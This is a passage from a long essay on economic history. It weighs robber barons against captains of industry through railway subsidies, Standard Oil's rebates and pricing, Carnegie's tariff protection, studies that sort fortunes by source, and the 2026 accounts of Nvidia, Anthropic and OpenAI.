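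By the early 1900s Hill dominated the northern routes through both the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific, the subsidised line he had once competed against. He and the banker J. P. Morgan had combined the two railways under a holding company, but the Supreme Court ordered it dissolved in 1904.

### Who gained from the railways

Economists have tried to measure how much the railways benefited people other than their owners. In 1964 Robert Fogel estimated that moving the same goods by water and wagon in 1890 would have added about 2.7 per cent of national income to the cost. Moving a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon. By this method, railways were worth most where boats could not go, and even there the country would have coped without them.

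*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) argues that Fogel's method misses most of the gain from railways. Suppose a workshop in a remote county spends $80 on materials, wages and equipment for every $100 of goods it sells, which was about the average for American factories of the time. Each extra $80 of inputs would produce another $100 of goods, but the owner cannot borrow, or prefers to sell less at a high price. If a railway then brings more customers and the workshop expands, the country gains $20 on every extra $100 of sales as well as the saving on freight.

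To test this, Hornbeck and Rotemberg compared counties using manufacturing census data from 1860 to 1880. They calculated each county's "market access", which depends on how cheaply it could trade with every other county and how large those markets were. Where market access grew by one standard deviation more, the value of manufacturing output minus the cost of its inputs grew by 20 per cent more. Local railway building did not explain the difference, so the gains came largely from distant changes in the network. Factories mostly expanded their existing production without becoming much more efficient.

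They then used a model of the whole economy to remove the railways from the America of 1890. If the population stays the same, national productivity falls by 5.5 per cent, on top of Fogel's 2.7. If people are free to live elsewhere, it falls by 27 per cent, but the country then has about two thirds fewer people, because the model assumes that immigrants stay away until those who remain are as well off as before. The 27 per cent figure also depends on how many businesses were too small. If only manufacturing had this problem, the loss is 16.5 per cent. If no sector had it, the extra loss disappears and only estimates like Fogel's remain. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025) puts the loss at 24 per cent even if the country had built the extra canals that Fogel proposed.

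Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the $8 billion invested in railways returned 48 per cent a year to society, and that the railways captured only 7 per cent of that return. Their estimate covers the entire network, including the busy eastern lines, so it doesn't contradict White and could be right even if some of the longest lines were premature. The estimate leaves out how the gains were shared and the losses of the Native nations whose land the western lines crossed.

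The 7 per cent figure applies to railways that made their money from traffic. The owners of Crédit Mobilier made theirs during construction, so it mattered little to them whether farmers or bondholders did well afterwards. A railway could therefore enrich its promoters and ruin its investors while still being useful to the country.

It could do this because track outlasts the company that lays it. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, notes that rails laid in the 1880s were still in use in the 1920s, when many of their first owners had already gone bankrupt. Regulators had also begun to limit what railways could charge, and a railway paid by weight and distance could not claim a share of a farmer's better harvest. Kshirsagar doubts that a crash in AI would leave as much behind, because he expects the chips in today's data centres to stay useful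 for only one to three years. Companies that own the chips often assume they will last longer, though not the forty years that rails did.

### Standard Oil and the price of kerosene

Rockefeller's defenders have a strong argument in the falling price of kerosene, the lamp fuel that was Standard Oil's main product. Henderson cites a 393 per cent rise in the output of petroleum products between 1880 and 1890 and a 61 per cent fall in their price. The output figure looks much too high. *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966) gives an index of refinery output that slightly more than doubles over about the same decade. Dividing the census value of refined products by that index suggests that their average value fell by about a third. That is still a large fall, and it happened while Standard had little competition in refining.

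But the price of crude oil was falling too. Ida Tarbell, the journalist whose 1904 history turned many Americans against the company, therefore looked at the margin between the price of crude oil at the wells and the price of refined oil for export, which had to cover transport, refining, barrels and profit. Most of the figures below come from her chapter on prices, reprinted as The Observatory's *The Price of Oil*. The last figure can be worked out from prices in a later part of the chapter, on PageTutor.

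| Date | State of the refining trade | Margin, cents a gallon |
|---|---|---|
| 1866 | Many competing refiners | 35 |
| June 1872 | Competition, with far too many refineries | 13.6 |
| November 1872 | Refiners agree to limit output | 17.7 |
| End of 1874 | The agreement has collapsed | 9 |
| End of 1876 | Rockefeller's new combination claims nine tenths of refining | 20 |
| 1879 | Independents open a pipeline to the coast | 5 |
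| January 1892 | Standard has more than four fifths of refining | About 4 |

The margin fell by about three quarters before Rockefeller controlled the trade. Tarbell credits pipelines, tank cars, cheaper freight and fierce competition among refiners, who by 1872 could process three times as much oil as people were buying. When the refiners combined, the margin rose. In the winter of 1876–77, one of Rockefeller's associates had a cargo that cost him less than 10 cents a gallon and sold it for 35. A Cleveland firm that had agreed to limit its output made $2.52 a barrel, up from 34 cents the year before. The high margin did not last, because foreign buyers turned to other fuels and the profits attracted new competitors.

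From 1879 to 1892, with Standard in charge, the margin fell by only about a cent, even though the company had cut its costs. *Predatory Price Cutting* (McGee 1958) reports that Standard bought 123 refineries, dismantled at least 75 of them and ended up refining much more oil in only 20 places. Its profits rose from about $8 million in 1885 to more than $16 million in 1888, according to Tarbell's chapter on PageTutor, and she admitted that part of them came from real economies. Standard was in a similar position to the water miller in her first year, who kept most of the savings because nobody else could undersell her.

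Tarbell had reasons to dislike Rockefeller. His rise had hurt her father's business, and her brother worked for a rival oil company. But she took her prices from trade publications, where anyone could check them. *Kerosene Is King* notes that reformers of the time had to find something other than price to interest households in a campaign against a company that had made their lamp fuel cheaper.

### Rebates, and payments on rivals' oil

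Critics of Standard Oil point to its dealings with the railways. From 1868, railways secretly gave the company rebates on its freight charges. At times they also paid it "drawbacks" on oil that its competitors shipped. Standard's defenders say that it earned both by lowering the railways' costs.

Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, accepts part of this defence. The Lake Shore Railroad said that sixty carloads of oil a day would let it run whole trains of oil from Cleveland to New York. Each car would make the round trip in ten days instead of thirty, so it would need $300,000 worth of cars instead of $900,000. Standard also took on the risk of fire and built its own loading platforms. But nobody has shown that the rebates were in proportion to the savings. And in the early years Standard could promise sixty carloads only by including oil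 from other Cleveland refiners, who did not get the same credit for it.

The drawbacks are harder to defend. In 1871 several railways and a few chosen refiners, including Rockefeller's Standard Oil, planned a scheme called the South Improvement Company. In Crane's example, the listed freight rate is $2.00 a barrel. A member would get back 50 cents on each barrel it shipped, plus a drawback of 50 cents from the full $2.00 an outsider paid on each of its own barrels. Public anger ended the scheme before any oil moved under it. By then Rockefeller had used it to persuade other Cleveland refiners that they had no future, and in 1871 and 1872 Standard acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 to 40 refineries. Standard later argued that some of those sales came before anyone signed the scheme's contract. Crane replies that the terms were settled by late 1871 and that the refiners had heard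 about them.

A later agreement with the New York Central shows how one contract could include both a fair payment and an unfair one. The railway used Standard's warehouses for other refiners' oil and paid Standard 18 cents a barrel for handling, which looks like an ordinary fee. The railway also paid Standard 10 per cent of the freight charge, however long the oil stayed in the warehouse. The percentage applied to the rate listed for Standard, not to what the competitor paid, so the railway owed Standard the same amount even if it secretly gave an independent refiner a discount. This gave the railway less reason to offer one.

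Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railways helped to create such a powerful customer because they were running a cartel and needed someone to police it. Each railway was tempted to win extra traffic by secretly cutting its rates. Standard moved its shipments from line to line so that each kept its agreed share, and in return the railways charged other refiners more. On this theory, Standard's power over prices depended on the railways' cartel and vanished whenever the cartel broke down. That fits well with the low margin of 1879, when Standard had about nine tenths of the country's refining but the new pipeline had given independents another way to reach the coast.

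*The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly* (Klein, 2012) says almost everyone now accepts that preferential rates were crucial to Standard's rise in the 1870s. It names two recent dissenters, Michael Reksulak and William Shughart. *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly* (Priest, 2012) is more cautious and says the company's success "is not well understood". But if the rebates were even partly a reward for policing a cartel, Rockefeller gained some of his position by private exclusion, which Folsom's test misses.

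### The dispute over predatory pricing

Tarbell also accused Standard of predatory pricing, or selling below cost to drive out competitors and then raising the price. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this charge in 1911. In 1958 John McGee of the University of Chicago went through the trial record and found no case in which Standard had used predatory pricing to ruin a rival refiner or force one to sell.

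McGee also argued that selling at a loss to drive out rivals made no sense. A company with 75 per cent of a market sells three times as much as its rivals combined, so if everyone loses a cent on each gallon, it loses three times as much money. Its rivals can close for a while and reopen when the price recovers, and if they go bankrupt, someone else can buy their plants. It would be cheaper to buy the rivals out at the start with a share of the coming monopoly profits, and McGee thought Standard had done this. He said his findings were "not a verdict of acquittal", because a monopoly built by agreement can still raise prices for consumers, even if the rival refiners were not harmed.

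Courts and economists later cited McGee as proof that predatory pricing hardly ever happens. Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, objects that McGee never compared Standard Oil's prices with its costs. When a former employee described a price war and a current one denied it, McGee treated the charge as rebutted. James Dalton and Louis Esposito later reread the same record and found managers who admitted to selling at a loss. In one Midwestern case, Standard cut its price from 12 cents a gallon to 5, when freight alone cost 2. Leslie thinks their definition of predatory pricing is too broad, but he accepts several of their examples. He also cites a 1907 government report, not mentioned by McGee, which found that Standard's company in St Louis went from a profit of 2.4 cents a gallon to a loss of 1.3 cents while attacking new competitors.

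McGee was careful about some of his evidence. A witness blamed Standard for the fall in the number of Cleveland's kerosene peddlers from 115 in 1902 to 40 in 1908. McGee pointed out that the city had gained nearly 84,000 natural gas meters in those years, so many households no longer needed kerosene.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. McGee's best evidence concerns how Standard came to dominate refining, and the record of purchases supports him on that. Leslie's best evidence concerns local kerosene sales after Standard was already dominant. Standard probably built its monopoly mainly by buying competitors, with help from the railways, and sometimes defended it by selling at a loss. McGee was wrong to make the stronger claim that Standard may never have cut prices to reduce competition.

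### What the break-up did

The Supreme Court ordered Standard to dissolve into separate companies in 1911. The free-market Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* argues that this was a mistake. New oil discoveries and new competitors had already reduced the company's share of refining from about 90 per cent to less than 70. One of those competitors, Royal Dutch Shell, entered the American market after Congress repealed a protective tariff in 1909. This suggests that the tariff had been helping Rockefeller, which weakens the case for calling him a pure market entrepreneur. Standard's customers also had to wait about thirty years for its share to fall that far.

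Rockefeller kept his shares in the 34 successor companies after Standard Oil's break-up, and his fortune rose from about $300 million to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. Economists who tested several explanations for the increase found no support for any of them. The price of gasoline nearly doubled between October 1911 and January 1913, but Americans were also buying cars, so we cannot tell what the price would have been if Standard had not been broken up.

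The critique also contains a good argument for the break-up. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana company, had found a way to get more than twice as much gasoline from a barrel of crude oil. Standard's head office thought it foolhardy to build the process at full scale. The Indiana company went ahead once the break-up made it independent, and the other successors later copied it. Standard's size had helped it cut the cost of its existing operations, but here it seems to have delayed a new process.

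### Carnegie, the tariff and Homestead

Carnegie is a clearer case of someone who was very good at production and also had government help. He tracked the cost of each step in making steel, replaced machinery before it wore out and ran his mills as hard as he could. Steel rails sold for nearly $70 a ton when his first big mill opened in 1875 and for less than $20 by the late 1890s. Henderson notes that steel prices fell 53 per cent in the 1880s, while consumer prices fell 7 per cent.

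A high tariff protected American steelmakers throughout this period. From 1870 foreign manufacturers paid a duty of $28 on each ton of steel rails they sold in the United States. If British rails cost $40 a ton delivered to New York before duty, American mills could charge up to $68 before a railway would buy abroad, provided they did not undercut one another. They sometimes formed pools to prevent this. Congress cut the duty to $17 in 1883, and by the end of the century Carnegie's costs were low enough for him to export.

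Tarbell studied the tariff after Standard Oil. In *The Tariff in Our Times* (Tarbell, 1911), she says that Americans of the 1850s had accepted protection for young industries only until those industries could stand on their own. Average duties on taxed imports were 20 per cent in 1857 and nearer 50 per cent when she wrote. She argues that Congress would have abolished the duties on iron and steel by then if it had kept to the voters' idea of protection. Carnegie himself said in 1908 that the steel industry no longer needed them, but he had sold his company seven years earlier.

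The falling price does not show how much good or harm the tariff did. Protection may have given American steelmakers the confidence to build large mills sooner. It may also have made railways, and everyone who shipped by rail, pay more for years than they would have with British steel, which was also getting cheaper. To choose between these accounts, we would need to know how fast Carnegie would have cut his costs without the tariff.

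Carnegie's workers had been told that the tariff protected their wages. At the Homestead mill near Pittsburgh, skilled men had a contract that tied their pay to the price of steel, with a guaranteed minimum. In 1892 the company wanted to lower the minimum. Carnegie was in Scotland and left the matter to his manager, Henry Clay Frick, who locked the men out and sent for 300 armed guards from the Pinkerton agency. A battle on 6 July killed about ten people. The governor sent in the state militia, the mill reopened with other workers, and by November the strike was over and the union broken.

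Carnegie's cost-cutting benefited buyers of steel but hurt some of his workers. He later gave away most of his fortune, much of it to libraries, and people who call him a captain of industry often count that in his favour. Thomas Carlyle, who wanted manufacturers to form lasting bonds with their workers, would have given him little credit for the libraries and would have disapproved of his company's conduct at Homestead.

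### Chosen cases and missing comparisons

Forrest McDonald's claim that political entrepreneurs invariably produced worse and more expensive goods is too strong for these histories. The Union Pacific was corrupt but built a railway that people went on using, and Carnegie made some of the cheapest steel in the world while protected by a tariff. Folsom's milder claim, that most businessmen fall mainly into one category, is harder to judge, because Vanderbilt, Hill and Rockefeller each competed hard when they were small and joined or arranged a combination when they were large. Luigi Zingales would expect that pattern, but three famous careers are too few to show how common it was.

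Writers on both sides chose their cases knowing how they had turned out. Folsom's book has six profiles, all of people he admires, and no chapter on the men who built railways without subsidies and went broke. His opponents have had little reason to write about subsidised companies that did what Congress asked. A reader who sees only Hill and Villard will think that subsidies lead to failure, whether or not subsidised railways failed more often than others.

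No one can observe the 1860s without Crédit Mobilier or the 1880s without the tariff. Hornbeck and Rotemberg come closest by modelling the United States without railways, but their estimate of the railways' effect changes from 5.5 per cent to 27 per cent depending on whether the model lets people leave the country. A case history usually depends on a similar comparison, but its author seldom states it. When Henderson credits Rockefeller with cheap kerosene, he assumes that the hundred or more refiners Standard bought would not have made it just as cheap.

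Case histories are still the best way to find out how someone gained a fortune, and they have revealed methods, such as the drawback, that nobody would have guessed from a company's profits. To learn how often people got rich in each way, we would have to start from a list of rich people compiled by someone who didn't know how they had made their money.

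## Studies that sort large fortunes by their source

In June 1892 the New York *Tribune* published a list of everyone in the United States reputed to be worth at least a million dollars. The newspaper favoured the protective tariff and resented the charge that it was making people rich, as Kirkland explains in *Rhetoric and Rage Over the Division of Wealth in the Eighteen Nineties*. It therefore described how each person had made the money and separated protected industries from unprotected ones. According to City Journal's *The Millionaire Capital of America*, the work took 18 months, and 1,500 merchants, bankers, lawyers and others supplied 4,047 names.

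The *Tribune*'s list has weaknesses. The millionaires did not provide the information, and E. L. Godkin, the editor of the *Nation*, thought that public opinion made such fortunes "as large as popular credulity will bear". The list also gives no amounts, so John D. Rockefeller counts the same as a grocer with barely a million dollars. But its compilers tried to name every millionaire in the country, which Burton Folsom and his opponents never did.

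### Did the tariff make the millionaires?

Within months, both sides of the tariff debate cited the *Tribune*'s list of millionaires as evidence. *Giving Them the Lie*, an article from the protectionist *American Economist* that a Nebraska newspaper printed during the 1892 election campaign, said that most of the millionaires had made their money in unprotected industries. It named the ten richest men, who had made their fortunes in railways, oil, New York real estate and finance. It said these occupations had no more to do with the tariff than with "the spots on the sun". On the other side, the Ann Arbor Argus' *Tariff Trusts* pointed to a list of a hundred trusts in protected industries and said that hundreds of their officers were among the *Tribune*'s millionaires.

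The economic historian Hugh Rockoff (2008), in *Great Fortunes of the Gilded Age*, sorted the *Tribune*'s entries by industry and found that manufacturing was the main source of 996 of the 4,050 fortunes. The tariff mostly protected manufacturers, though it also helped some mines and farms. Adding every mining, farming and inherited fortune brings the total to 2,019, or just under half. So the protectionists were probably right that most of the millionaires owed their fortunes mainly to something other than the tariff, but their opponents could still point to hundreds of millionaires in protected industries.

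The Rhode Island entries show how much the count depends on the person counting. Small State Big History, a website on the state's past, reprints the 46 entries with a tally that puts 28 in protected industries, 2 in the making of patented goods and 16 in unprotected industries. Nine of the 46 fortunes began with Brown & Ives, a firm that had traded with India and China long before its heirs invested in cotton mills. The tally can reach 28 only by counting several of those heirs as protected. Someone who classified them by how the family first got rich would have put them with the unprotected merchants.

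David Goff of Pawtucket is harder still to classify. He made his first money from cotton wadding during the Civil War and then took up worsted braid, which the *Tribune* admitted "would have been a failure except for the tariff of 1867". The *Tribune* nevertheless concluded that the tariff had nothing to do with the foundation of his fortune. That may be literally correct, since he was already rich in 1867, but it leaves open how much of the fortune he would still have had in 1892 without the tariff.

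One of the ten richest men, Collis Huntington, owed none of his fortune to the tariff but much of it to the government, because he co-founded the subsidised Central Pacific railroad. That makes him a political entrepreneur in Folsom's terms. His fortune still counted as unprotected in the *Tribune*'s terms, because the newspaper had asked only about the tariff, one of several kinds of favour that Congress was granting.

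### Making a fortune and enlarging it

Rockoff asked more broadly whether the great fortunes had come from the period's new technology. The *Tribune* named a second source of wealth for 2,623 of the 4,050 millionaires, and sometimes a third.

| Source of wealth | Main source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 996 (25%) | 348 (13%) |
| Inheritance | 807 (20%) | 29 (1%) |
| Wholesale trade | 474 (12%) | 168 (6%) |
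| Finance and insurance | 356 (9%) | 727 (28%) |
| Real estate | 355 (9%) | 644 (25%) |
| Retail trade | 353 (9%) | 179 (7%) |
| Transport | 208 (5%) | 277 (11%) |
| Mining | 147 (4%) | 70 (3%) |
| Everything else | 354 (9%) | 181 (7%) |

People with large fortunes made their first money in many trades, but more than half of those with a second source of wealth had found it in finance or real estate, where returns were good. American shares rose about ninefold between 1870 and 1899, including dividends and adjusting for inflation. In central Chicago, a foot of street frontage worth $1,000 in 1877 was worth $4,000 fifteen years later.

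Such gains fit neither of Folsom's two categories well. A meatpacker who bought a Chicago lot and held it for fifteen years asked nobody for a privilege, but holding the lot did not make anything better or cheaper either. The lot became more valuable because other people moved to Chicago. Most of the increase was a rent on the location, like the miller's rent on the only fast stream. Henry George, who wanted to replace all taxes with a single tax on land, had started his career in San Francisco. In 1892, 33 of the city's 156 millionaires had got rich from mining and 18 from real estate.

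Rockoff also compared the *Tribune*'s list with a shorter one from 1902 to see who had stayed rich through the depression of the 1890s. He reports that only 18 of 473 real estate millionaires dropped out, compared with 531 of 959 in manufacturing. The real estate figure is probably a mistake, because his table for Boston shows 17 real estate millionaires dropping out there, which would leave one for the rest of the country.

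A larger difficulty is that classifying fortunes by industry doesn't show how they were made. The table would list Andrew Carnegie, who benefited from a tariff, George Corliss, who patented his steam engine, and a brewer with neither advantage all as manufacturers. The inheritance category is even less informative about method, since it would group the heirs of a slave trader with those of an honest grocer. The share of millionaires who were heirs also varied greatly by city. City Journal reports that nearly 40 per cent of New York's millionaires had inherited at least part of their money, while Rockoff found only 7 heirs among 280 millionaires in Chicago.

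### Forty-three robber barons

The historian Chester Destler came closer to judging methods when, in 1946, he examined 43 of the most famous robber barons and asked what each had contributed. By Rockoff's account, Destler thought three of them genuinely innovative: Cyrus McCormick in farm machinery, George Pullman in railway sleeping cars and Henry Rogers in oil. Several more had improved a process, including Carnegie, Cornelius Vanderbilt and three of the big meatpackers. Others had introduced something new in advertising, finance or business methods. In total, 38 of the 43, or 88 per cent, had made some innovation.

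This is often good evidence against the view that the robber barons only took what others had made. But the test does little to separate robber barons from captains of industry, since 88 per cent of the robber barons pass it. It also counts new methods in finance, so it could count an ingenious extractive scheme like the Union Pacific promoters' Crédit Mobilier. Destler also chose his 43 robber barons for their fame, so we cannot tell whether they innovated more than their forgotten competitors.

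Rockoff more usefully concludes that the typical robber baron was the first to use a technology to gain a decisive cost advantage, though he neither invented it nor was the first to apply it. The technology was usually what the historian Alfred Chandler called continuous-flow production, in which materials move steadily through a factory instead of in batches. James Duke used it to make cigarettes, the Chicago meatpackers used it to process carcasses, and Henry Ford later used it to make cars. Someone who spreads a technology this way can benefit many buyers without inventing anything. Yet Rockoff adds that the same people often succeeded through ruthless ambition and a willingness to break the law, and that many "fully deserved the title of Robber Baron".

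The result also depends on how rich someone must be to count. In Equitable Growth's *Robber Barons* (1998), the economist Brad DeLong looked only at Americans whose wealth was at least about 20,000 times the country's average income per person, and found that most of the early ones had built or financed railways. Fortunes with a government subsidy somewhere in their history were much more common among these few than among the *Tribune*'s wholesalers and shopkeepers. DeLong also asked how a country could curb corruption without slowing investment and growth.

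### Billionaires with political connections

These counts did not measure how the fortunes affected other people. To measure that, the economists Sutirtha Bagchi and Jan Svejnar sorted the world's billionaires by how they made their fortunes, then compared how fast their countries' economies grew. *Does Wealth Inequality Matter for Growth?* (Bagchi and Svejnar 2013), the first full version of the study, explains the procedure in detail.

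They started from *Forbes* magazine's lists of billionaires for 1987, 1992, 1996 and 2002. For each person, they searched newspapers from around the world to see whether political connections had brought favouritism or explicit government support. If they concluded that the person would not have become a billionaire without it, they coded the fortune as politically connected. They coded all other fortunes as unconnected, including those of people who knew politicians but had not needed their help to become billionaires.

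Business-friendly conditions that everyone enjoyed did not count as a political connection. Hong Kong and Singapore offered such conditions, so neither had a politically connected billionaire in any of the four years. In Indonesia under President Suharto, knowing Suharto could decide who got an import licence. One example in the study is the Indonesian timber magnate Prajogo Pangestu. His companies had borrowed more than a billion dollars from state banks, rescheduled some of their debts on unusually good terms, and stood to gain from steep new tariffs that would protect their petrochemical plant. Another is India's Birla family, which managed officials so well that it often obtained exclusive licences for businesses that did not yet exist.

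Bagchi and Svejnar then added up each country's connected and unconnected fortunes separately and divided each total by the size of its economy. They used these figures to explain how fast income per person grew over the next five years, up to 2007. Their method, a fixed-effects regression, compares each country with itself at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as climate or legal tradition. They also allowed for income inequality, poverty, schooling, the country's initial income and the price of investment goods. The data contain 395 observations, each covering one country for five years, but only 126 include any billionaires.

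An increase of one standard deviation in connected wealth was associated with slower growth afterwards, by 0.60 percentage points a year. This is a large difference, since average growth was only 1.9 per cent. Unconnected wealth had no statistically significant link with growth.

Mexico's telephone industry shows how a connected fortune might do such damage. Carlos Slim built his fortune on Telmex, the country's dominant telephone company. In 1999 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported that a typical basket of telephone services cost about three times as much in Mexico as in member countries generally. Mexico had fewer than 10 telephones per 100 people, while Poland, the member with the next fewest, had 20. The government had let Telmex charge competitors high fees for using its network so that Telmex could connect more households, but the country added no new lines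 in 1996 and 1997.

The statistical result is less secure than the example. Three of the five countries with the most connected wealth were Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the Asian financial crisis hit all three in 1997, the year after the third list. If cronyism helped to cause the crisis, as it may have, the result is partly real. But much of the result may instead reflect bad luck in a handful of countries. Bagchi and Svejnar repeated the analysis without the most extreme changes in exchange rates, which should remove some of the crisis's influence, and say that their findings held. But they worded the published version, Bagchi and Svejnar (2015), more cautiously. The abstract of the working paper referred to an "effect" on growth, while the later abstract refers to a "relationship".

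### DeLong's objection

DeLong raised a simpler problem when the article came out. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015), he wrote that, unless he had misread the article, its abstract should also have stated that the difference between the effects of connected and unconnected wealth was not statistically significant.

One kind of wealth had a significant link with growth and the other did not, but this doesn't show that the two links differ. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate for connected wealth is −1.0, with a standard error of 0.4, and the estimate for unconnected wealth is −0.3, with a standard error of 0.5. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and researchers usually call an estimate significant if its size, ignoring the sign, is at least about twice its standard error. Connected wealth passes that test and unconnected wealth does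 not. But the gap between the estimates is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.64 if the two errors are independent, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Separating robber barons from captains of industry depends on the difference between how politically connected and unconnected fortunes relate to growth. Bagchi and Svejnar have reasonable evidence that connected fortunes go with slower growth, but they have not shown that unconnected fortunes are any better. They also found no sign that unconnected fortunes go with faster growth, as one might expect if the owners were captains of industry. Unconnected owners may still have done a lot of good. If someone invents a product that is sold everywhere, most of the benefit may go to buyers in other countries, and this method would not link that benefit to the inventor's fortune.

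The coding rule makes the comparison harder still. Bagchi and Svejnar deliberately counted only people who quite clearly owed their billions to politicians, a group that held between 4 and 13 per cent of all billionaire wealth in any one year. This protects them from the charge of labelling people unfairly, but it leaves everyone whose political help was moderate, discreet or unreported in the unconnected group. Carnegie would probably have been in that group, since he might well have become extremely rich without the tariff. If some of those politically aided fortunes also slowed growth, the comparison would understate the difference between purely political and purely commercial fortunes.

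In 2000 Randall Morck, David Stangeland and Bernard Yeung compared self-made billionaires with heirs and got a more hopeful answer. Countries grew faster if self-made billionaires had more wealth relative to the size of the economy, and slower if heirs did. But this division doesn't separate fortunes that depended on political connections from those that didn't. Several Russians made their own billions after 1996 by acquiring state companies from Boris Yeltsin's government, while the heir to a chain of shops may have no political connections.

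### The richest Americans in 1918 and 2025

Other comparisons measure only the size of fortunes, not their source. The economist Paul Krugman's *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses* (2026) compares the five richest Americans on *Forbes*'s first list, from 1918, with the fifteen richest in 2025. He took fifteen because the population had more than tripled. The modern group's wealth was much larger relative to both the country's total wealth and its national income.

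Krugman concludes that wealth at the very top is more concentrated now than at any time during the Gilded Age. His evidence doesn't quite establish that, because his only comparison year is 1918 and most historians end the Gilded Age around 1900. But the change since 1918 is large, and it matters for politics regardless of how the owners made their money. He cites a *New York Times* finding that 300 billionaires supplied 19 per cent of political contributions in the 2024 election.

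He considers all of the older men ruthless and does not treat them as captains of industry. He describes Rockefeller's control of oil refining as "a sort of financial Strait of Hormuz". He prefers them to their successors because many gave huge sums to the public, while Elon Musk and Larry Ellison, the head of the software company Oracle, have given away less than 1 per cent of their fortunes. Giving is a third test, separate from how people got rich and what their businesses did, so someone could pass it after failing the other two.

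### Coding fortunes from AI

Bagchi and Svejnar's lists end in 2002, before anyone had made a billion dollars from modern AI. Their rule is clear enough to try on newer fortunes, but it only sorts people into groups. Their result is about the growth of whole countries, so it cannot show whether a particular person has done harm.

Jensen Huang is the easiest case. He helped found Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips for computer games, and researchers later found that such chips were very good at training AI. A coder who searched the newspapers would probably find no political favour that he needed to become a billionaire, and would code him as unconnected. That seems right, but under this rule the coder would reach the same answer whether Nvidia's profits came from a better chip or from control of a choke point.

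Musk is much harder to code. He was already one of the richest people in the world when he founded xAI in 2023, so his classification depends on Tesla and SpaceX. Tesla borrowed from the federal government and SpaceX won NASA contracts when both badly needed money. If a coder thinks they would have failed without this help, it looks like the explicit government support that the rule describes. But other carmakers could borrow from the same programme, and NASA was buying a service it needed. Another coder could reasonably compare this with Hong Kong's general friendliness to business and put Musk in the unconnected group.

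His later work in the Trump administration raises a timing problem, because the main test is whether someone would have become a billionaire without help, and he had already been one for more than a decade. A footnote extends the rule to people who benefited from connections while "growing the wealth", so favours after the first billion might count, but it sets no minimum size for them. For a fortune of several hundred billion dollars, how the rule treats later favours could matter more than how the owner made the first billion.

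The founders of Anthropic became billionaires on paper because investors expected the company to make large profits. A researcher who searched old newspapers for political favours would probably find none that made the difference, and would classify the founders as politically unconnected. But the value of their shares depends partly on future laws and court decisions, and old newspapers cannot show who will benefit from those.

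Even after the laws are passed, the rule may not classify them well. Suppose a government lets every AI developer train on authors' work without paying for it. Bagchi and Svejnar would treat this as part of the general business climate because anyone may use the permission, although only a few companies can afford the computing power to make much use of it. Similarly, a law requiring safety tests that cost a billion dollars would keep out nearly every company without naming any. In Suharto's Indonesia, a coder could tell a personal favour from a general policy by asking who else could get the same licence. But in an industry with a handful of leading firms, a policy that is formally open to everyone can still be worth billions to the same few people.

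## Prices, profits and competition in the AI industry

Anthropic's founders became billionaires because investors expect profits that the company has yet to make. The accounts of Anthropic, its suppliers and its rivals show who is already making money from AI, and prices partly show how much buyers gain.

### Sales and losses in late 2026

So far, chipmakers have made most of the profit. Nvidia reported sales of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. At that rate, its customers spend more than $430 billion a year on its data-centre products, not counting buildings and electricity. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia's net profit was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents on each dollar of sales. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of what it sold, was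 74.8 per cent.

The two leading independent AI developers sold much less and lost money.

| Company | Quarter | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | To 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion |

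The last column mixes three measures. Net profit includes taxes, interest and gains on investments, while an operating result leaves them out. OpenAI's adjusted figure also leaves out some operating costs. In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, Dina (2026) takes this figure from press reports. Anthropic also has an adjusted measure, which excludes pay in shares and some charitable charges. By that measure, its profit was 15 per cent of sales, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

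The sales figures are not quite comparable either. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. The difference could be large. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The fees Anthropic paid them rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, an increase equal to about a sixth of its revenue in that period.

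Cloud companies don't usually report their AI profits separately. Amazon's cloud division kept a little over a third of its sales as operating profit in both 2024 and 2025, but much of that came from ordinary computing.

### Reading an operating loss

OpenAI's loss could mean that it sells its services for less than they cost to provide, whether to please customers or to ruin competitors, but it could also come from spending on research. If the water miller spent 2,000 pence designing her mill and earned 800 pence above her running costs in her first year, her accounts for that year would show a loss of 1,200. American accounting rules treat most research this way. An AI developer must usually count research on next year's model as a cost this year, whereas a railway can count new track as an asset and spread its cost over decades.

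*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming its operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes rose in value. These notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, so they became more valuable as the company did, and accountants record that rise as a loss to the company.

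Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which a journalist made public. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and it paid nearly half of those costs to Microsoft, which was also one of its main investors. Losses like these don't show that customers are getting a bargain, because some of the money may be going to whoever owns the computers.

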